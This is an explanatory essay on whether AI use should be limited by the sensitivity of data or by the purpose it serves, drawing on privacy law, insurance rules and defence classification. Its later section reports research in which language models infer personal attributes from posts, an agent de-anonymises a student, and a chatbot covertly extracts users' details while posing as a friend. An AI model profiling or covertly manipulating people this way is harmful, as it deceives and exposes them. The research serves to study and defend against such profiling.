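# Restricting AI by purpose of use rather than by data sensitivity

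## Two ways of limiting what AI may be used for

Laws, contracts and workplace rules restrict what people may do with artificial intelligence (AI). A data-based limit depends on the kind of data involved. For example, a hospital might forbid its staff to paste patient records into a chatbot for any purpose. A purpose-based limit depends on the task or decision that the AI serves, so a state might forbid health insurers to let software refuse a treatment, no matter which records the software reads. Privacy law developed largely around categories of data. Now that AI takes part in decisions about care, credit, jobs and military targets, a number of lawyers and engineers argue that regulators should look at the decision instead.

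### The basic terms

Sensitive data means the categories that a law or an organisation singles out for stricter handling, and all other data is ordinary. *Data Is What Data Does* (Solove, 2024) gives the usual list from privacy law: health, genetic and biometric data, race or ethnicity, sex life and sexual orientation, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, and trade union membership. Governments also classify files, but to protect national security rather than the privacy of the people who appear in them.

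Sensitive and non-sensitive data are hard to separate because sensitive facts about a person can be inferred from data that does not state them. Tech Policy Press describes an experiment in which researchers gave GPT-4, now an old OpenAI model, a Reddit post about a nasty intersection on the writer's commute and asked it to guess where the writer lived. Models of that generation could already infer personal details from such text with some precision. Cruder methods can also work. *A new framework for global data regulation* (Graeden, Rosado and colleagues, 2023) points out that a loan applicant's device type, operating system and email domain are often used to measure creditworthiness, and that they correlate with membership in groups protected by discrimination law.

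Repurposing is using data or a model for an end other than the one it was collected or built for. European law already restricts this for personal data. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not process it further in a way incompatible with them. *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* (2021) lists the exceptions: a new purpose close enough to the old one, the person's consent, and needs such as scientific research. The restriction is harder to apply to models. *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI* (Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier, 2024) gives the example of patients who agree to the use of their records in clinical research. Once someone has anonymised those records or trained a model on them, an insurer could reuse the result to score risks, or an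 employer to screen applicants. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier regard this as a gap in EU law and want the purpose restriction to apply to the model as well as the data.

The provider develops a model or system and supplies it to others, and the deployer uses it in its own work. For example, a software firm that sells a dictation tool is a provider, and the clinic that buys it is a deployer. A system's intended purpose is the use the provider says it is for. The European Commission's *Article 3*, which contains the definitions in the EU's AI Act, defines that purpose by what the provider states in the instructions, technical documentation and sales material, so a salesperson's promise can count. A general-purpose model can do many tasks, and companies build it into many products. Its provider usually publishes a usage policy, a contractual list of permitted and forbidden uses.

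### One letter, four uses

A hospital discharge letter gives the patient's diagnosis, treatment, drugs and follow-up. All of it is health data, which anyone would classify as sensitive.

A hospital secretary runs a letter through an AI spell-checker. Little depends on the result, although the program could cause harm by changing one drug name to another. Most of the remaining risk is in where the text goes and who keeps a copy.

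The patient's family doctor has a model summarise the letter before an appointment. The stakes are higher, since a summary that omits an allergy could hurt someone, but the doctor can check the original and makes the decision.

The insurer's software reads the same letter, finds that part of the treatment was not medically necessary, and denies payment. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which 84% of large health insurers in 16 states used AI for some operational purpose, though not necessarily for denials. The letter's sensitivity does little to prevent this use, because HHS, the US health department, counts adjudicating claims and reviewing medical necessity among the ordinary payment activities for which an insurer may use a patient's record.

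Newer state laws do restrict the insurer by regulating the decision itself. In 2025 four states passed bills against the use of AI to deny claims or prior authorization (the insurer's approval before treatment), according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026). Arizona's bill requires a health care provider to review the case independently before the insurer can refuse. RISE's *AI health insurance laws* reports that Washington followed in June 2026 with a law that allows only licensed physicians or other health professionals to deny a request on grounds of medical necessity. PYMNTS's *Insurers Move AI Upstream Into the Care Decision* finds that nearly all of these laws treat steps of the same workflow differently, allowing the insurer to use AI to flag, recommend and pre-screen but restricting its use in denials.

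Lastly, an employer's ranking tool reads the letter and a pile of CVs, and puts an applicant with a heart condition at the bottom. The data rule helps more here. HHS explains that a hospital or doctor cannot give the letter to an employer without the patient's authorization unless another law requires it. But the rule generally governs what care providers disclose, not what employers ask, so it offers much less protection when the applicant hands over the letter herself. A tool could also reach a similar ranking without any health record, by treating a nine-month gap in a CV as probable illness.

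The letter is the same in all four uses, so a rule based only on the letter must treat them alike. A rule strict enough to prevent the ranking would also prevent the secretary from using the spell-checker. Allowing the spell-checker therefore means preventing the ranking some other way.

### Ordinary images and a military target

The reverse case comes from the 2026 war between the United States and Iran. On 27 February, the day before the war began, a Chinese company called MizarVision published satellite images showing the positions of dozens of American aircraft at Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia. Less than 48 hours later, Iranian fire hit the base and fatally wounded an American serviceman. According to *Vers un renseignement spatial accessible à tous ?* (Duveiller, 2026), written for the French foreign-policy institute IFRI, the company gathers satellite pictures, radar, webcam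 footage and ship-tracking signals, and its AI counts aircraft and marks hangars, fuel depots and missile batteries in close to real time. All of this data is commercial or public. Farmers, city planners and disaster relief workers use the same sort of imagery, and Duveiller concludes that whether a satellite is civil or military depends only on how its data is used.

Public evidence has not settled whether these pictures guided those missiles, according to Asia Times, and US officials disagree about how serious a threat such companies pose, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chinese firms market Iran war intelligence ‘exposing’ U.S. forces* (2026). Iran had another possible source of images, a high-resolution Chinese satellite that its Revolutionary Guards had reportedly bought in late 2024. In May, without waiting for proof of the link, the US government sanctioned MizarVision for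 publishing the images. The U.S. Department of State's *Disrupting Iran’s Overseas Military Procurement Networks* (2026) lists the company beside Earth Eye, a firm that the department accuses of providing imagery to Iran. It is much safer to make the weaker claim that AI can turn unclassified pictures into something a missile planner would want.

People have tried both kinds of limit on this imagery. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that most large sellers have policies that restrict or prohibit such end uses, which are purpose-based limits written into contracts. MizarVision still posted pictures that appeared to come from Western satellites, although the American seller Vantor said it sells nothing to Chinese entities. InternetUA's *Супутник показав ступінь пошкодження військових і ядерних об’єктів Ірану* (2026), drawing on the BBC's coverage, reports that another American company, Planet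 Labs, withheld images of nearly 800 places in Iran at the US government's request and later restored them. This data-based limit treated ordinary pictures as sensitive for a few months.

### What each limit catches

These cases fall into four groups, based on the kind of data and the seriousness of the decision. A limit "catches" a case if it restricts the use of AI in that case.

| | Minor decision | Grave decision |
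|---|---|---|
| **Sensitive data** | Spell-checking the discharge letter; summarising it for a doctor who has the original. A data-based limit catches these although little is at stake. A purpose-based limit leaves them alone. | Denying the claim; ranking the applicants. A data-based limit catches these, unless it exempts the use (as with claims review). A purpose-based limit catches them. |
| **Ordinary data** | Mapping crops from a commercial satellite image. Neither limit catches this, and neither needs to. | Choosing a military target from commercial satellite images. A data-based limit misses this. A purpose-based limit catches it. |

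The data-based limit fails in two cells, where it restricts the spell-checker and allows the targeting. Graeden and colleagues call these errors over-regulation and under-regulation, and they blame rules that treat data and tools separately from the outcomes they produce. (They developed the paper with participants in a symposium funded by Meta, which has an obvious interest in how strictly governments regulate data.) In one of their examples, a chatbot that helps customers navigate an insurer's website carries far less risk than a system the same insurer uses to approve or refuse potentially lifesaving treatment.

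The purpose-based limit gets all four cells right, but this is partly because the columns sort cases by the gravity of the decision, which is also what a purpose-based limit is based on. Some harms involve no decision. If the company behind the spell-checker keeps copies of discharge letters and a thief steals them, the patients suffer even though nobody used AI to decide anything about them. For someone mainly worried about exposure, a limit based on data sensitivity is therefore right to restrict the case in the top left cell.

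A case can also move between cells. Inference moves it from the bottom row to the top, as when a lender's software works out something about an applicant's ethnicity from her email domain. Repurposing moves it from left to right. Graeden and colleagues give the example of a seemingly harmless algorithm for estimating house prices that a police force uses to direct patrols towards poorer neighbourhoods. A rule based on the algorithm's declared purpose would miss this, so purpose-based limits also have gaps whenever a system's actual use differs from its declared purpose.

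### Most laws are mixtures

Few laws restrict use by purpose alone or by data sensitivity alone. HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, protects one category of data but, as HHS explains, permits its use without the patient's authorization for treatment, payment and health care operations. The GDPR lists sensitive categories of data and also has a general restriction on repurposing personal data. The AI Act defines an "emotion recognition system" by both its purpose (identifying or inferring emotions or intentions) and the data it uses (biometric data).

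A limit on how AI is used in a decision can require it to read more sensitive data, whereas a rule designed only to keep health data away from AI would have the opposite effect. Colorado's law on insurers, as PYMNTS describes it, requires AI-assisted reviews to be based on the patient's individual clinical history and not on group data. Maryland and Washington have similar requirements. The theory is that a refusal that ignores the patient's own circumstances does more harm than letting the software read more of the patient's record.

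### Where the positions part

Much of the disagreement is about whether the category of data predicts harm. Solove thinks it does not. He calls the sensitive categories arbitrary and their borders blurry, and he argues that inference makes nearly all personal data potentially sensitive, so a law that accounts for inference ends up covering everything. But category may be useful even as a rough predictor, because anyone can identify a medical record before knowing how it will be used, and a rule can then apply before any harm occurs.

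Another dispute is whether general-purpose models have a purpose at all. One model could perform all four jobs on the discharge letter. CEE Legal Matters describes two readings of the AI Act. Under the first, such a system has no specific intended use by definition, so most of the responsibility should pass to the deployer. Under the second, a provider that includes a high-risk application in its acceptable-use policy has acknowledged it as a function of the product and should be responsible for it. The second reading gives providers a reason to write their policies carefully.

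Purpose is also harder to check than sensitivity. A program can scan a file for diagnoses and patient names, but the purpose is usually not in the file. A doctor and a claims reviewer might send a model the same letter with the same request for a summary. *Catch-Only-One* (2025) addresses the related problem that anyone who holds released data can feed it into any model. It proposes recoding the data so that one authorised model can still read it while other models' performance collapses, and the method worked across a range of image and vision-language models. This limits which model can use the data, but not what that model is used for. If the authorised model is a general-purpose one, it can still be used both to summarise the letter for the doctor and to help the reviewer deny the claim.

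Finally, people disagree about who may set the limits. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024) observes that developers may want to set their own restrictions where they find government regulation weak or absent, and examines the licence terms they use to do so. Governments also disagree with each other. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) reports that the Trump administration has recommended federal legislation that would override many state AI laws. This could put state restrictions on AI denials in doubt. Between countries, there may be no agreed authority. According to Duveiller, when American officials objected to the purpose of MizarVision's images, the Chinese government replied that the images came from open sources and that this was common practice in the market.

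## The case for limiting AI by the sensitivity of data

A data-based limit can take effect before anyone knows what an AI system is for. A hospital can mark a file as a patient record as soon as someone creates it, and software can then stop the file from leaving the hospital's network. A purpose-based limit tends to take effect later, after someone has used the file for a forbidden purpose and the person affected has noticed.

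A limit based on sensitivity also works when people lie about why they want the data. A man who copies a list of patients to blackmail them will not write that on a request form. He may even copy it before he has a plan, when there is no purpose yet for a rule to forbid.

Finally, exposure can do harm by itself, as with the stolen discharge letters. A woman whose neighbours learn that she has HIV cannot change her diagnosis as she could change a stolen password. A court may also order a provider to disclose a copy of her data held on its server, a use that neither she nor the provider had in mind.

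### A ban with exceptions

The GDPR's rule on sensitive data, *Article 9 Processing of special categories of personal data*, prohibits processing data in the categories Solove lists unless an exception applies. Biometric data is covered only when the purpose is to identify someone uniquely, so staff portraits are ordinary data until someone uses face recognition to identify the people in them. "Processing" includes storing and sending, so pasting a file into an AI tool counts as processing.

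Article 9 has ten exceptions. One is explicit consent for specified purposes, and another covers data that the person has "manifestly made public". Most of the others are defined by purpose, such as meeting duties under employment law, pursuing legal claims, providing health care, protecting public health and doing research. Article 9 therefore bans processing based on the type of data but allows it for certain purposes.

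A personnel manager who wants a chatbot to summarise a year of sick notes needs an exception before she starts, because the notes are health data, and saving time does not qualify. The employment exception might help if the law obliges her company to handle the notes, but she would still have to show that using the chatbot to summarise them was necessary to meet that obligation. A doctor who wants to use AI on a discharge letter is better placed, because there is an exception for diagnosis and treatment. That exception applies only if the person processing the letter owes a duty of secrecy or works under the responsibility of a professional who does, so the doctor must also consider who runs the AI tool.

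Article 9 is harder to apply than it looks, partly because it covers data "revealing" some of these facts, and the EU's courts have read that to include data from which someone could infer them. Its consequences for AI may also change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that member states had agreed a position on amending the EU's data laws. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that this position would allow the use of sensitive data to train AI models, with new safeguards. The member states rejected a separate European Commission proposal to narrow the definition of personal data. Negotiations could not start until the European Parliament had settled its own position, so Article 9 still applied unchanged.

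### A checklist for removing sensitivity

HIPAA draws a sharper line, because it binds only certain organisations and sets out how they can turn sensitive data into ordinary data. It applies to "covered entities", which are health insurers, clearinghouses (which convert billing data between formats) and care providers that bill electronically. A firm that handles patient data for a covered entity is a "business associate" and must sign a contract accepting many of the same duties.

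A hospital or other covered entity can take a record out of HIPAA's privacy rule by deleting 18 kinds of identifier. These include names, telephone numbers, email addresses, medical record numbers, full-face photographs and all dates about the patient more exact than a year. Postal codes must also be deleted, except that the first three digits may stay if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover. The entity must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify the patient. Alternatively, a statistical expert can determine that the risk of identification is very small. After either procedure, the rule no longer applies to the record, and the hospital may put it into any AI tool for any purpose.

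The hospital secretary with the discharge letter can therefore either use a tool whose supplier has signed a business associate contract or remove the identifiers first. Deleting the name is not enough, because the letter also gives the dates of admission and discharge. The rest of the text may identify the patient too. If the letter describes a goalkeeper who broke his wrist in the town's cup final, the secretary and many other people in the town could name him, so she fails the actual-knowledge test even after removing every identifier on the list.

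The drawback of this clarity is that HIPAA's protection depends on who holds the record. If a patient pastes her own hospital letter into a consumer chatbot, the letter is as revealing as it was in the hospital, but HIPAA generally does not protect it there. Neither she nor the chatbot's provider is a covered entity, and the provider is not working for one.

### Levels for files and machines

The US government classifies information by the damage that its unauthorised disclosure could do to national security. Information is Confidential if officials expect damage, Secret if they expect serious damage and Top Secret if they expect exceptionally grave damage. The label does not depend on what a reader wants the information for. Controlled unclassified information, such as some technical drawings of military equipment, is below these levels but still needs protection.

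The Defense Department applies the same idea to computers. It gives each cloud service an Impact Level, which sets the most sensitive information the service may hold:

- Level 2 covers public and other non-critical information.
- Level 4 covers controlled unclassified information.
- Level 5 covers the more sensitive part of that information and unclassified national security systems.
- Level 6 covers classified information up to Secret.

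Because large models usually run in the cloud, these levels determine where a model may run and what staff may give it. An officer checks a file's marking against the tool's level. A controlled maintenance report can go into a Level 4 service but not into a public chatbot. A Secret version needs a Level 6 service on a separate network, so an officer cannot simply copy the text into an ordinary browser.

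A limit on purpose can instead be set by contract, as in the usage policy that the AI company Anthropic applied to the department's use of its model, Claude, which was authorised for Levels 4 and 5. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the US District Court for the Northern District of California found that the policy was purely contractual, that Anthropic could not enforce it technologically, and that the company could not directly see how the department used the model. Separate networks work without the supplier knowing how a model is used, but they do not limit its purpose. A Level 5 model could use the same unclassified records to schedule truck repairs or to help plan an attack.

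Labels on individual items can also understate the sensitivity of a collection. US classification rules allow officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal something that the separate items do not, but somebody has to notice that they do. A model that reads a thousand unclassified reports in an afternoon may produce such a compilation before any official has considered whether to classify it.

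### Counting people and devices

The US Justice Department's rule on bulk sensitive data (28 CFR Part 202) addresses this problem of scale with numerical thresholds. Since April 2025 it has restricted transactions that give certain foreign parties access to Americans' data. The department's compliance guide, *Data Security Program* (2025), lists six "countries of concern": China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. The rule also applies to "covered persons", including companies with headquarters in those countries, foreign companies at least half owned by those countries' governments, and foreigners who live mainly in those countries.

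The argument for data-based limits is strongest here. The guide says these countries could use the data for espionage, blackmail, suppressing dissent and targeting journalists. An American court cannot hold a foreign intelligence service to a promise to use health records only for research, so the practical choice is whether the service gets the records at all.

The rule, as published in the Federal Register (2025), sets a different threshold for each kind of data:

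| Kind of data | The rule applies above |
|---|---|
| Human genomic data | 100 people |
| Other human 'omic data, such as data on proteins | 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers | 1,000 people |
| Precise location (within 1,000 metres) | 1,000 devices |
| Personal health data | 10,000 people |
| Personal financial data | 10,000 people |
| Certain linked identifiers, such as a name with a Social Security number | 100,000 people |

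A company cannot avoid the rule by sending a large file in small pieces, because the count covers all transactions between the same two parties over 12 months. If a file mixes types of data, the lowest relevant threshold applies. The health records of 5,000 patients fall below the threshold for health data, but if the file also contains their fingerprints from a biometric system, the threshold drops to 1,000 and the rule covers the file.

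Suppose an analyst at an American clinic wants to upload the records of 12,000 patients to a paid AI service run by a company based in China. The rule treats cloud services as vendor agreements, so the upload is a restricted transaction, allowed only if the clinic meets federal security requirements and the rule's other conditions. If the records include the patients' genomes, the rule prohibits the upload unless an exemption or licence applies. If the service belongs to an American company, the rule generally doesn't restrict the upload, even if its purpose is to decide which patients to stop treating.

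The rule covers bulk data even if it has been anonymised or encrypted, whereas HIPAA exempts anonymised data. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (2024), part of the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, had argued for treating such data differently because these techniques make it much less likely that anyone could link it to individuals. The US Department of Justice maintains that countries of concern can still identify people from anonymised data in aggregate. Both claims can be true, because a typical company has little to compare an anonymised file with, while an intelligence service may have years of stolen or purchased records.

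The rule also covers some models. In one Federal Register example, the American subsidiary of a company from a country of concern trains a chatbot on bulk health data and licenses its parent to use it. If the chatbot can reproduce the training records, and the subsidiary knows or should know this, the licence is a prohibited sale of data. The limit still depends on access to the records, so a chatbot that could not disclose them would fall outside this example, however the parent used it.

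The rule's numbers make it precise, but it must also define which data to count. CCIA (2024), a technology trade association, warned that the draft definition could cover all bulk personal data regardless of sensitivity. The final version rules out that reading by referring specifically to "sensitive personal data". Other boundaries are still odd, because the same data can be ordinary or sensitive depending on how the seller describes it. A plain list of home addresses is ordinary contact data, even if the seller describes it as the homes of people who watched most of a television series. The same list becomes sensitive if the seller describes it as the addresses of military officers in a particular county.

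Under the rule, companies still have to establish what someone knew. A fibre-optic cable operator does not "knowingly" break the rule when a customer sends forbidden data through the cable. But a cloud company that specialises in health data and stores encrypted files for a well-known genomics clinic should realise what the files contain, and it breaks the rule if it gives technicians in a country of concern access to them. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ's Data Security Program Is Blurry on Audits, Recordkeeping* (2025) found that ambiguities about key requirements remained even after the department issued its guide.

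### Why a rule on use alone may come too late

The opposing argument was prominent in 2014. Bedoya and Vladeck, in comments filed with a US government agency, quote a report by the president's science advisers which recommended that policy focus more on how people use big data and less on how they collect and analyse it. Craig Mundie, a senior figure at Microsoft, made a similar case that year in *Foreign Affairs* magazine. On this view, companies already held so much data that limiting collection was impractical, and most of the harm came from particular uses.

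The legal scholar Chris Hoofnagle objected that rules on use alone leave companies free to collect without limit, and that abuse of what they collect is hard to detect. The more data a company holds, the more ways it has to misuse it, and the misuse happens on its own computers. A rejected job applicant doesn't see the records behind the decision. A regulator would have to discover a forbidden use and then prove it with evidence that the company mostly holds. The regulator would not need to investigate whether the company misused the applicant's medical record if the company never had it.

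This is a good argument against relying on purpose alone, and AI has strengthened it because people now tell chatbots things they would once have told only a doctor. But it supports limits on data collection in general rather than special treatment for sensitive categories. A company that avoids health records but keeps ten years of shopping and location data has done little to meet Hoofnagle's objection. The argument also works best before anyone has collected the data. A hospital needs medical records to treat people, and an insurer needs some of them to pay claims, so for these organisations the remaining question is how they use the records.

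### Liability for what goes into a system

Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023), in *The risks of risk-based AI regulation*, proposed regulating AI through its inputs for a different reason. They were writing about the draft of the EU's AI Act, which sorts systems largely by use and places the heaviest duties on the riskiest uses. They thought regulators should start with what goes into a system, particularly the data it uses in operation, rather than start with the enormous range of possible harms and work backward to the causes.

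Their complaint was partly statistical. The draft required training data to be relevant, representative, free of errors and complete. Nobody can tell whether a dataset is free of errors without a good idea of the truth it is supposed to represent, and even text from the whole internet contains only what people chose to publish. Data also goes stale as the world changes. The final Act softened the requirement, so data must be error-free and complete only "to the best extent possible". They were also sceptical of human oversight, because people are too slow to check every output and rare failures may not appear in a sample.

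They would replace most of the duties on high-risk systems with liability for companies when a system breaks existing law, and divide that liability according to the source of the bad input. The developer would be liable for data problems that arise independently of what the provider or users do, for example when the world changes or privacy law makes information unavailable. Other problems come from strategic behaviour, such as feeding a system false data to manipulate its results. The deployer would be liable for these if the system rarely needs updating, while the developer and deployer would share liability if it keeps learning from new data.

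Under this approach, if a car park uses a camera to read licence plates, the developer would have to supply an update when the country changes the layout of its plates, but the operator would bear the loss if drivers got in with fake plates. If a chatbot learns from its users, both the model's developer and the company that runs the chatbot would be liable, because neither can prevent manipulation alone. Kretschmer and colleagues would let developers escape liability only if they had disclosed enough about their inputs. This would give companies good reason to record what data they used and to know how to retrain the model when something goes wrong.

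The proposal gives only limited support for restricting AI by the sensitivity of data. Its "inputs" are data of every kind, and a wrongly labelled photograph of a licence plate matters as much as a medical record if it causes the same damage. It also lacks the main attraction of a data-based limit, the chance to stop a file before any harm occurs. Liability begins with an unlawful result, and companies look after their inputs because they fear having to pay for it. The proposal does share the view that it is easier to record and correct inputs than to foresee every possible use.

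### Whether staff obey

A limit based on data sensitivity is hard to administer if employees can easily get around it, and in most organisations they need only a web browser to do so. Surveys suggest that many employees ignore such limits. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025 for *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. Almost half of the employees who used AI at work admitted using it in ways that broke their employer's policies, such as uploading sensitive company information to free public tools. The true share may be higher, because people may under-report behaviour that could get them dismissed. But the figure covers several kinds of violation, so it does not mean that almost half had uploaded restricted data.

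Harmonic Security, which sells software to control what staff send to AI tools, analysed the content of a sample of a million prompts and 20,000 uploaded files from April to June 2025. It found sensitive information in about 4% of the prompts and 22% of the files. The company benefits from alarming numbers, and its definition of sensitive information included source code and business documents as well as personal data. It also did not measure how many of these uploads broke a rule, and some employers allow staff to put confidential files into approved tools. The difference between prompts and files is still plausible, because people choose each word they type but may not remember everything in a spreadsheet they upload.

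These results are evidence against bans that consist only of a memo to staff. They are weaker evidence against data-based limits in general, because the software that produced Harmonic's figures can also warn employees or block uploads. The software can do little to stop a doctor from photographing a letter with her own phone and sending the picture to a chatbot on her personal account. Employers can make this less tempting by providing an approved tool that is good enough for the job.

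## The case for limiting AI by purpose

Even if every employee obeyed the rules on sensitive files, somebody would still have to decide which files are sensitive. Daniel Solove, an American law professor, argues that nobody can do this well, because how dangerous data is depends on how people use it. His *Data Is What Data Does* is about privacy law in general, but much of the case for limiting AI by purpose rests on the same reasoning.

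### Solove's argument

Solove starts from the claim that different kinds of personal data are too tangled to separate. A supermarket's sales records contain no diagnoses, but a customer who suddenly stops buying anything with gluten has probably revealed something about her health. Machine learning finds many correlations that no person would think to look for, so nobody can read through a large file and certify that it reveals nothing sensitive.

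Lawmakers then have two options, and Solove thinks both are bad. If the law protects only data that states a sensitive fact outright, companies can infer the fact from other data. A shop, for example, could guess a customer's religion from the day of the week on which they never buy anything. If the law also protects data from which someone could infer a sensitive fact, nearly all personal data may qualify as sensitive. Many privacy laws use this wider definition, and Solove concludes that most organisations are already breaking them on a vast scale.

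Solove also objects that no coherent theory explains which categories are on the list, and the laws in the previous section support his objection. The US rule on bulk data sets thresholds for precise location and personal finances, which are not on the GDPR's list, but none for religious belief or trade union membership, which the GDPR protects. A good explanation is that the Americans were worried about foreign spies and the Europeans largely about discrimination. This also supports Solove's case, because it means that each list depends on who might use the data and for what.

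Ordinary data can also cause grave harm. A home address is in none of the GDPR's special categories, but a violent man can use it to find his former wife. A law that gives extra protection only to certain categories of data gives none to her address, however much danger she is in.

Solove therefore wants legal protection to be proportionate to harm and risk. An earlier draft had the word "use" in its subtitle, but he dropped it before publication, and the final version refers to the risks of collecting and transferring data as well as using it. This answers much of Hoofnagle's objection that rules on use alone let companies collect whatever they like. A company that hoards medical records creates a risk before it uses them, and Solove's principle would allow a regulator to act on that risk. But this also means his argument only partly supports regulating purpose alone.

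The examples of harmless uses of sensitive data and harmful uses of ordinary data show that a data category is an unreliable guide to harm. They don't establish Solove's stronger claim, that a regulator can learn nothing meaningful from the data alone. Someone who finds a box of HIV test results on a train knows that it is dangerous without knowing who might pick it up next. The stronger claim holds only if sensitive facts are so easy to infer from ordinary data that a box of shopping receipts would be about as revealing, which people can test.

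### The same idea in 2014

The worry about inference, and the proposal to regulate use instead, are at least a decade old. In January 2014 President Obama asked for a review of big data and privacy, and the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) supplied the technical part in *Big Data and Privacy* (2014). PCAST wanted policy to focus on "actual uses", by which it meant specific events that can harm a person or a group. In nearly all of these events, a program acts on data or on the results of analysing it. PCAST argued that it takes both the program and the data to cause the harm.

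PCAST's reasons were mostly practical. The people who collect data often can't tell what they have, because a sensitive fact may emerge only when somebody combines two datasets or invents a new algorithm. Those who analyse data are hard to regulate because their work touches nobody directly and outsiders may never see it. PCAST thought it most feasible to regulate the people who use the results, since that is where the harm occurs. It made exceptions for plainly private settings, such as a health questionnaire, where limits on collection might work, and for material so repugnant that possessing it is a crime, such as images of child sexual abuse.

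The PCAST working group included Craig Mundie, then senior adviser to Microsoft's chief executive, and Eric Schmidt, Google's executive chairman. In an essay that year, Mundie proposed putting personal data in a "wrapper" of machine-readable rules. A program would need permission to open the wrapper, regulators would audit what it did next, and serious misuse would be a crime comparable to fraud.

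The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *The Concerted Effort to Remove Data Collection Restrictions*, called the push to limit data use instead of collection a lobbying effort by American business. He suspected that companies feared limits on collection more because they could slowly loosen limits on use once they had the data. *Data Minding*, a reply to Mundie in *Foreign Affairs*, also argued that limits on collection should remain central to privacy law. Microsoft's interest in the outcome doesn't make Mundie wrong, but Schneier's suspicion is still a serious problem for purpose-based limits, because a company can quickly rewrite its terms of use.

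### What models can infer from ordinary posts

In 2014 the claim about inference was partly a forecast. Language models made it much easier to test because they can read text that nobody has organised into a dataset. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known test, which included the commute comment described earlier.

The researchers took 520 public Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments, written between 2012 and early 2016. They spent about 112 hours reading every profile themselves and recording what they could work out about eight attributes: age, sex, location, place of birth, education, occupation, income and relationship status. They then gave the comments to nine models and asked each for its three best guesses about every attribute.

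GPT-4 did best. Its first guess matched the researchers' answer 85.5% of the time, and one of its three guesses did so 95.2% of the time. It was most accurate on sex (97.8%) and least accurate on income (62.5%). For location, where it had to name a place rather than choose from a list, it scored 86.2%. The human readers could use search engines and see which forum each comment came from, advantages the models lacked. Staab and colleagues estimated that the models needed about a hundredth of the money and a 240th of the time that the human readers did.

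The researchers then removed names, places, dates, ages, organisations and similar details with a commercial anonymisation tool. GPT-4 still got the location right about 55% of the time, because people also reveal where they live through slang and local habits. This is a problem for any rule that treats sensitive data as ordinary once a list of identifiers has been deleted. The tool worked best on the easiest cases, in which people had more or less stated the fact, and cut accuracy from 85.0% to 43.9%. On the hardest cases, accuracy fell only from 69.2% to 61.5%, but those percentages imply a sample of 13, so the difference is a single answer.

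The study supports Solove less directly than it may seem to. None of the eight attributes is itself a special category under the GDPR, although place of birth may suggest ethnicity and relationship status may suggest sexual orientation. The 85.5% covers only attributes that a human reader had been fairly sure about. There were 1,066 of these, about two per profile out of a possible eight, even though the researchers had chosen forums where people were likely to reveal personal information. So GPT-4 could usually infer a personal fact that a careful reader could also infer, but the experiment does not show that nearly all data reveals something sensitive. The researchers also could not detect correct guesses about facts that the human readers had missed, so the experiment may understate what the models could infer.

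*GraphProfiler* (2026), a newer profiling tool, links a user's posts into a map of people, places and concepts, and cites the posts behind each guess. It was right 86.7% of the time on a synthetic benchmark with eight attributes and 84.6% on another dataset, PANDORA. These figures are close to GPT-4's from 2023, but the datasets differ, so we can't infer much from them about how much models have improved. Removing the cited posts made the guesses much worse than removing the same number of random posts did. So a few posts often reveal most of what the tool infers, and a user could rewrite only those.

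That result gives some hope to supporters of data-based limits, but a clerk who can recognise a medical record by looking at it would have to run a profiling model on someone's history to find the revealing posts. A better model next year might find different ones.

*What Your Posts Reveal* (2026) sets a harder and more realistic task. The attacker may use all of a person's public posts, including pictures, along with web search, maps and tools that estimate where a photograph was taken. The benchmark also separates vague guesses from precise ones, which matters because knowing someone's country is much less dangerous than knowing their street.

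Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling for Pennies*, built an AI agent that starts with little more than a person's name and employer or university. In under ten minutes, and for less than $3, it assembled a profile in which more than 90% of the facts were correct. They also describe how such an agent could name an anonymous student by combining facts that are each harmless by themselves. The student posts an acceptance email from a 2025 security conference with her name blacked out, and says that it is her first paper. Another of her posts praises the food near campus, and the platform displays her city. If the city has only one university, the agent could look for that university in the conference's public list of accepted papers and find her name.

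Chen and colleagues describe the wrong here as a breach of purpose, because people published the information for one limited reason and a stranger used it for another. That fits Solove's view. But purpose-based limits are hard to enforce against such a stranger. A regulator can inspect an insurer, but a stalker who spends $3 won't submit a risk assessment. One remaining safeguard is the model's refusal to help, but in 2023 models rarely refused. Meta's models refused none of Staab's requests, Anthropic's refused 2.8% and Google's 10.7%, and many of Google's refusals may have been reactions to upsetting subjects in the comments. Researchers are also working on ways to protect the people who write the posts. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) uses an attack prompt adapted from the 2023 study.

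A chatbot can also create revealing data by drawing people into conversation. Staab and colleagues simulated 224 conversations in which GPT-4 posed as a friendly companion while secretly trying to learn the user's age, sex and home. Another copy of GPT-4 played the user and was told not to reveal these facts, but the companion still guessed them correctly 59.2% of the time. Labeling existing files could not have prevented this, because the conversations produced new data. A ban on covert profiling would at least apply to the company running such a chatbot.

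### How far EU law counts inferences

In 2014 Mundie complained that the planned GDPR ignored sensitive facts that algorithms infer from public information. The EU's Court of Justice has since interpreted the law in a way that addresses much of his complaint, but this also brings the law closer to the position Solove warns about.

Case C-184/20, decided in August 2022, began when the head of a publicly funded body in Lithuania refused to file a declaration of his private interests. Lithuanian law required such declarations to name the official's spouse or partner, and the state ethics commission published them online. A partner's name is not sensitive in itself, but a reader who sees that a man's partner has a man's name can deduce his sexual orientation. The Court held that Article 9 protects data that reveals a sensitive fact indirectly, through comparison or deduction, because a narrower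 reading would weaken the law's intended protection.

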